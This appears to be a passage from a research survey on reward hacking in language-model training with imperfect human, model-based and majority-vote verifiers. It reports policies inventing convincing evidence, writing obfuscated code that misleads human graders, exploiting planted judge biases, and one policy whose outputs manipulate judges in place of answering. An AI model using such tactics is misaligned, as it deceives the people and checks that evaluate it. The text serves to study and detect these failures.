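The main experiment tested how training a policy on rewards that imitate human judgement affects that judgement. In one task, the policy answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers had reliable answers for both tasks but withheld them from training, so they could check whether what people approved was correct.

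For the reading task, one policy learned from a reward model built from careful human verdicts on similar arguments, and another learned from a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own in a pilot study. The policies had 7 billion parameters and were trained with PPO.

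The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written an answer. The table gives the share of wrong answers they approved, on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, and the share of all their verdicts that were mistaken:

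| Reward in training | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Guessing between two options would give the wrong verdict half the time, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three settings, but the answers were barely more correct.

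The judges took care, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained policy than on programs from the original one (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained reading policies gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming policy wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so students relied on their own simple tests, which wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for true correctness in a comparison run, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the inaccurate reward probably caused the misleading answers.

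These models were small by today's standards, and experts with more time might have caught more of the errors. The programming reward was also designed to resemble the students' checks, so tricks learned from it were likely to work on the students. The experiments from 2026 described below use language models in place of most human graders. This lets researchers grade thousands of answers throughout training, but they have to treat another model's grades as correct.

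### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others. They checked both judges' verdicts against those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of each.

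Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They counted each of these new credits as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong, weighted by the rubric, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

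These shares are much higher than the judges' ordinary error rates because they count only changes. Suppose that between two checks, an answer starts to meet 8 more of 100 criteria, and the judge credits those 8 but also starts to accept 5 that the answer still doesn't meet. The new mistakes affect only 5% of all verdicts but make up 38% of the new credits. The policy learns from differences in reward, so a judge that is right most of the time can still be wrong about many of the changes the policy learns from.

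The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In some, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In others, it credited a claim that the answer only implied. In the rest, it credited a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

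Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed that the weak judge's errors harmed the policy. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving and finished at 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak medical judge in the same way. Each setting had only one run.

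Developers can watch for this during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy every 20 steps, on a kind of task it hasn't trained on. The paper tracks how far the training judge overrates the policy and the share of criteria that it accepts but the stronger judge rejects. It also tracks the reward on the training tasks, because a supposed remedy could narrow the gap between the judges just by slowing training.

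Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the policy no longer sees the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of the run or nearly so, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop training.

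A judge that does well on most criteria may still do poorly on the difficult ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The strong judge did not solve the other problem, a rubric with the wrong criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when it did not.

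On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality. Judge models have biases, including a preference for long answers, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. That preference would have favoured the trained policy, so it can't explain why the panel preferred the original.

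The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead someone is much harder than listing facts that belong in it. During training, the share of "should contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

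This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a better-balanced rubric. The judge's accuracy still mattered. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the loss of overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. But when the panel judged without the rubric, it did not prefer either policy trained with the strong judge to the original model overall.

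Gupta and Joshi describe other studies in which the rubric made a large difference. In one, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with a reference answer, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without one. In another, the score fell from 23.4 to 2.9 when researchers reversed the meaning of a rubric's criteria, while leaving some criteria out did gradual damage. Gupta and Joshi compare the reversed rubric to a verifier with a negative *J*, which rewards bad answers more often than good ones, and the incomplete rubric to one with a small positive *J*.

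### Planted biases

Natural judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues therefore added one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checked for one habit, such as using certain words, ending with a blessing, praising the answer itself or following a fixed format. The reward was the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the answer had the habit.

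They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, one of general instructions and one of health questions. The table shows the step at which the habit had clearly taken hold and the reward had pulled away from the first judge's score:

| Tasks | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
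| | Blessings | – | Never |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| | Fixed format | – | Never |

The odds ratio compares how common the habit was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the habit was more common in good answers. Within each set of tasks, habits with higher ratios took hold earlier. This resembles the earlier finding about conditional advantage, since learning to write good answers also reinforces any habit that comes with them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the habits were too rare to be discovered in time.

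They also varied the size of the bonus. The rewarded words took 139 steps to appear in 20% of the top-scoring health answers with a bonus of 0.3, 93 steps with a bonus of 0.5, and 80 steps with a bonus of 1. A larger bonus also pushes answers with these words into the top-scoring group, so part of this difference may come from the measurement. The size of the bonus hardly mattered for the fixed format, which took about 170 steps each time. Qwen3-4B produced this format only 66% of the time even when told to use it, so skill may have limited its progress more than the reward did.

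The most harmful habit was one that the policy found late. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for blessings or for certain words, the score still rose slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4 respectively. With a bonus for self-praise, which the policy took 460 steps to exploit, the score fell to 36.1.

A bonus of 0.5 is large on a rubric scored from 0 to 1, and many natural biases are probably weaker. But the answer about fever gained slightly more than 0.3, the smallest bonus tested, from one wrong verdict on its most important criterion.

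Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for such habits by comparing answers from different stages of training. It wasn't told which habit the judge favoured, but it detected a problem in all six exploited runs and usually dated it to within about 16 steps. A simpler monitor, which read a few answers from each stage separately, missed three of the six. Every run in this test contained an exploit, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

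### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a score, which usually makes it more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges train better policies. They treated the large model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller judges. Some of these judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others, which had first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning, wrote out their own reasoning before scoring.

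Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up scoring high with its own judge and low with the large model. Larger judges only delayed this. Neither adding a KL penalty nor giving the judge a rubric written by the large model prevented it.

The large model rated the policies trained with reasoning judges very highly. Ordinary accuracy tests of the judges would not have predicted the difference between these policies and those trained with non-reasoning judges. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the large model more closely than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

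But when the researchers read 100 answers from one successful policy, they found that all of them were deceptive, with text that manipulated the judge in place of a useful answer. The large model rated this text highly, and several attempts to warn it in its instructions failed. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, a different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's outputs to a baseline model's 89.6% of the time. This put the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

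The policy had never trained against either judge, just as Wen and colleagues' policies had never trained against the people they misled. This is a serious problem for experiments that use a stronger judge to detect exploitation, because a trick that fools both the training judge and the stronger one looks like real progress. Using judges from several model families and having people occasionally read the outputs makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

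The result also depended on how the judges had learned to reason. When reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the large model's reasoning, the models trained against them again got high scores from the training judge and low scores from the large model. Judges that reasoned only briefly also did worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that imitation was essential to getting high scores from the large model, and it may also have given the small judges some of the large model's weaknesses.

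### Majority vote

Some methods use no outside judge. In majority voting, the policy answers the same problem many times, and each rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common and 0 otherwise.

Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one such run, the most common answer was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose the right answer is 21, and of 64 rollouts, 8 answer 12 and the other 56 give various rarer wrong answers. The majority label is 12, so the 8 rollouts that match it are wrongly rewarded, but the other 56 correctly get a reward of 0. Only 8 of the 64 rewards, or 12.5%, are wrong.

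When the most common answer to a problem is right, every reward based on it is right. The 8% of rewards that are wrong must therefore all come from the 63% of problems where the most common answer is wrong, and about 13% of the rewards on those problems would be wrong.

The 92% gives limited reassurance because, on a problem with a wrong label, the reward always goes to the policy's most common mistake, as with the most harmful answer keys described earlier. In the example, *J* is −0.125, so training makes the wrong answer, 12, more common. As more rollouts give this answer, more of the rewards become wrong, and if all 64 agree on it, every reward is wrong. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

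Majority voting can still help for a while, especially on small sets of problems. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. This gain is hard to interpret because the problems, like those in MATH-500, may have been in the model's earlier training data. On larger sets of problems, training with majority voting and similar rewards always collapsed eventually, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one case, the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. This can happen because a policy that gives the same answer to every problem always matches the majority answer and earns full reward.

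Training can also do harm that average accuracy doesn't show. In another study, training on majority votes made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the policy and only 0.7% newly solvable across three models, though average single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. The policies presumably became more consistent on problems they usually solved and stopped solving those they had solved only occasionally.

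### Confidence and the probability of a reference answer

Training can also reward the policy for confidence, which means giving high probabilities to the tokens it writes. This works only while confident answers are more likely to be right. As described earlier, a model trained on confidence alone ended up repeating a short template without ever answering.

It is unclear whether the scores should come from the current policy or from a fixed copy of the original model. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy learned to exploit a fixed copy after about 100 steps, while scores from the current policy worked for all 150 steps of the same experiment. In longer runs elsewhere, scores from the current policy also led to collapse.

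If the developer has a reference answer but no reliable way to compare it with the policy's own, the reward can be the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer after its own reasoning. Suppose *x* is the problem, *z* the reasoning, *a* an answer sampled after it and *a*\* the reference answer. A verifier that demands an exact match gives 1 when *a* equals *a*\*, so its average reward is

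$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}(a=a^*)\big]=\pi(a^*\mid x,z).$$

The probability reward therefore equals an exact-match reward on average, but it doesn't depend on which final answer the model happens to sample. Like exact matching, though, it can give almost no credit to right answers written in a different form.

Long reference answers have very low probabilities even when the policy's reasoning is good. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 0.01. A variant called RLPR instead rewards the average probability of the tokens, which would be 0.8 in this example. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, this score ranked an answer that humans had labeled right above one they had labeled wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based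 one, with ties counted as half. Right answers that are worded differently from the reference still tend to get too little credit.

### What a little trusted checking can do

Training on majority votes works much better when something outside the policy checks some of the answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a program tries to prove the majority answer in the proof checker Lean. Policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained on the true answers. One model, for example, averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with this method and 35.56 with the true answers.

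The proof step makes mistakes because another program first has to translate the problem and answer into Lean. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. But its errors have a different source from the policy's, so a wrong answer no longer earns a reward just because it is common.

In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A wrong majority answer does the most harm when the policy keeps rewarding itself for it, and random selection uses many of the labels on problems where the majority answer is already right.

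Even an inaccurate checker can help if it influences the choice of answer without deciding it. A third study used an external tool whose approved answers were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers the tool rejected made results worse, probably because a tool this inaccurate rejects many right answers.

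All three methods rely on problems that have right answers. For an essay or a medical consultation, an expert would have to provide the trusted check. Experts are slower and more expensive, and they may be easy to mislead, as Wen and colleagues found.

### What remains untested

Gupta and Joshi found no study that measures verifier errors while training a policy on long agentic tasks, such as running a research project. Researchers have only audited the graders for such tasks. Most of the training experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey use policies with at most 32 billion parameters. None of the experiments described above used rewards based on results that arrived months later.

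Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing rubrics that have more criteria about faults, use different weights, or change as the policy finds new ways to satisfy them. Wang and colleagues planted only one bias at a time, so they couldn't study how biases interact. Some evidence about rubrics comes from programming, where each test resembles one criterion. Plesner and colleagues, who replaced tests with judge models, warn that judges may make different kinds of mistakes on real rubrics.

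Gupta and Joshi also note that methods for combining judges who share mistakes have been tried only on fixed sets of answers. Wen and colleagues asked human graders only whether each answer was right. They suggest testing evaluators with different levels of expertise, and more detailed feedback, such as marking the faulty step in an argument.
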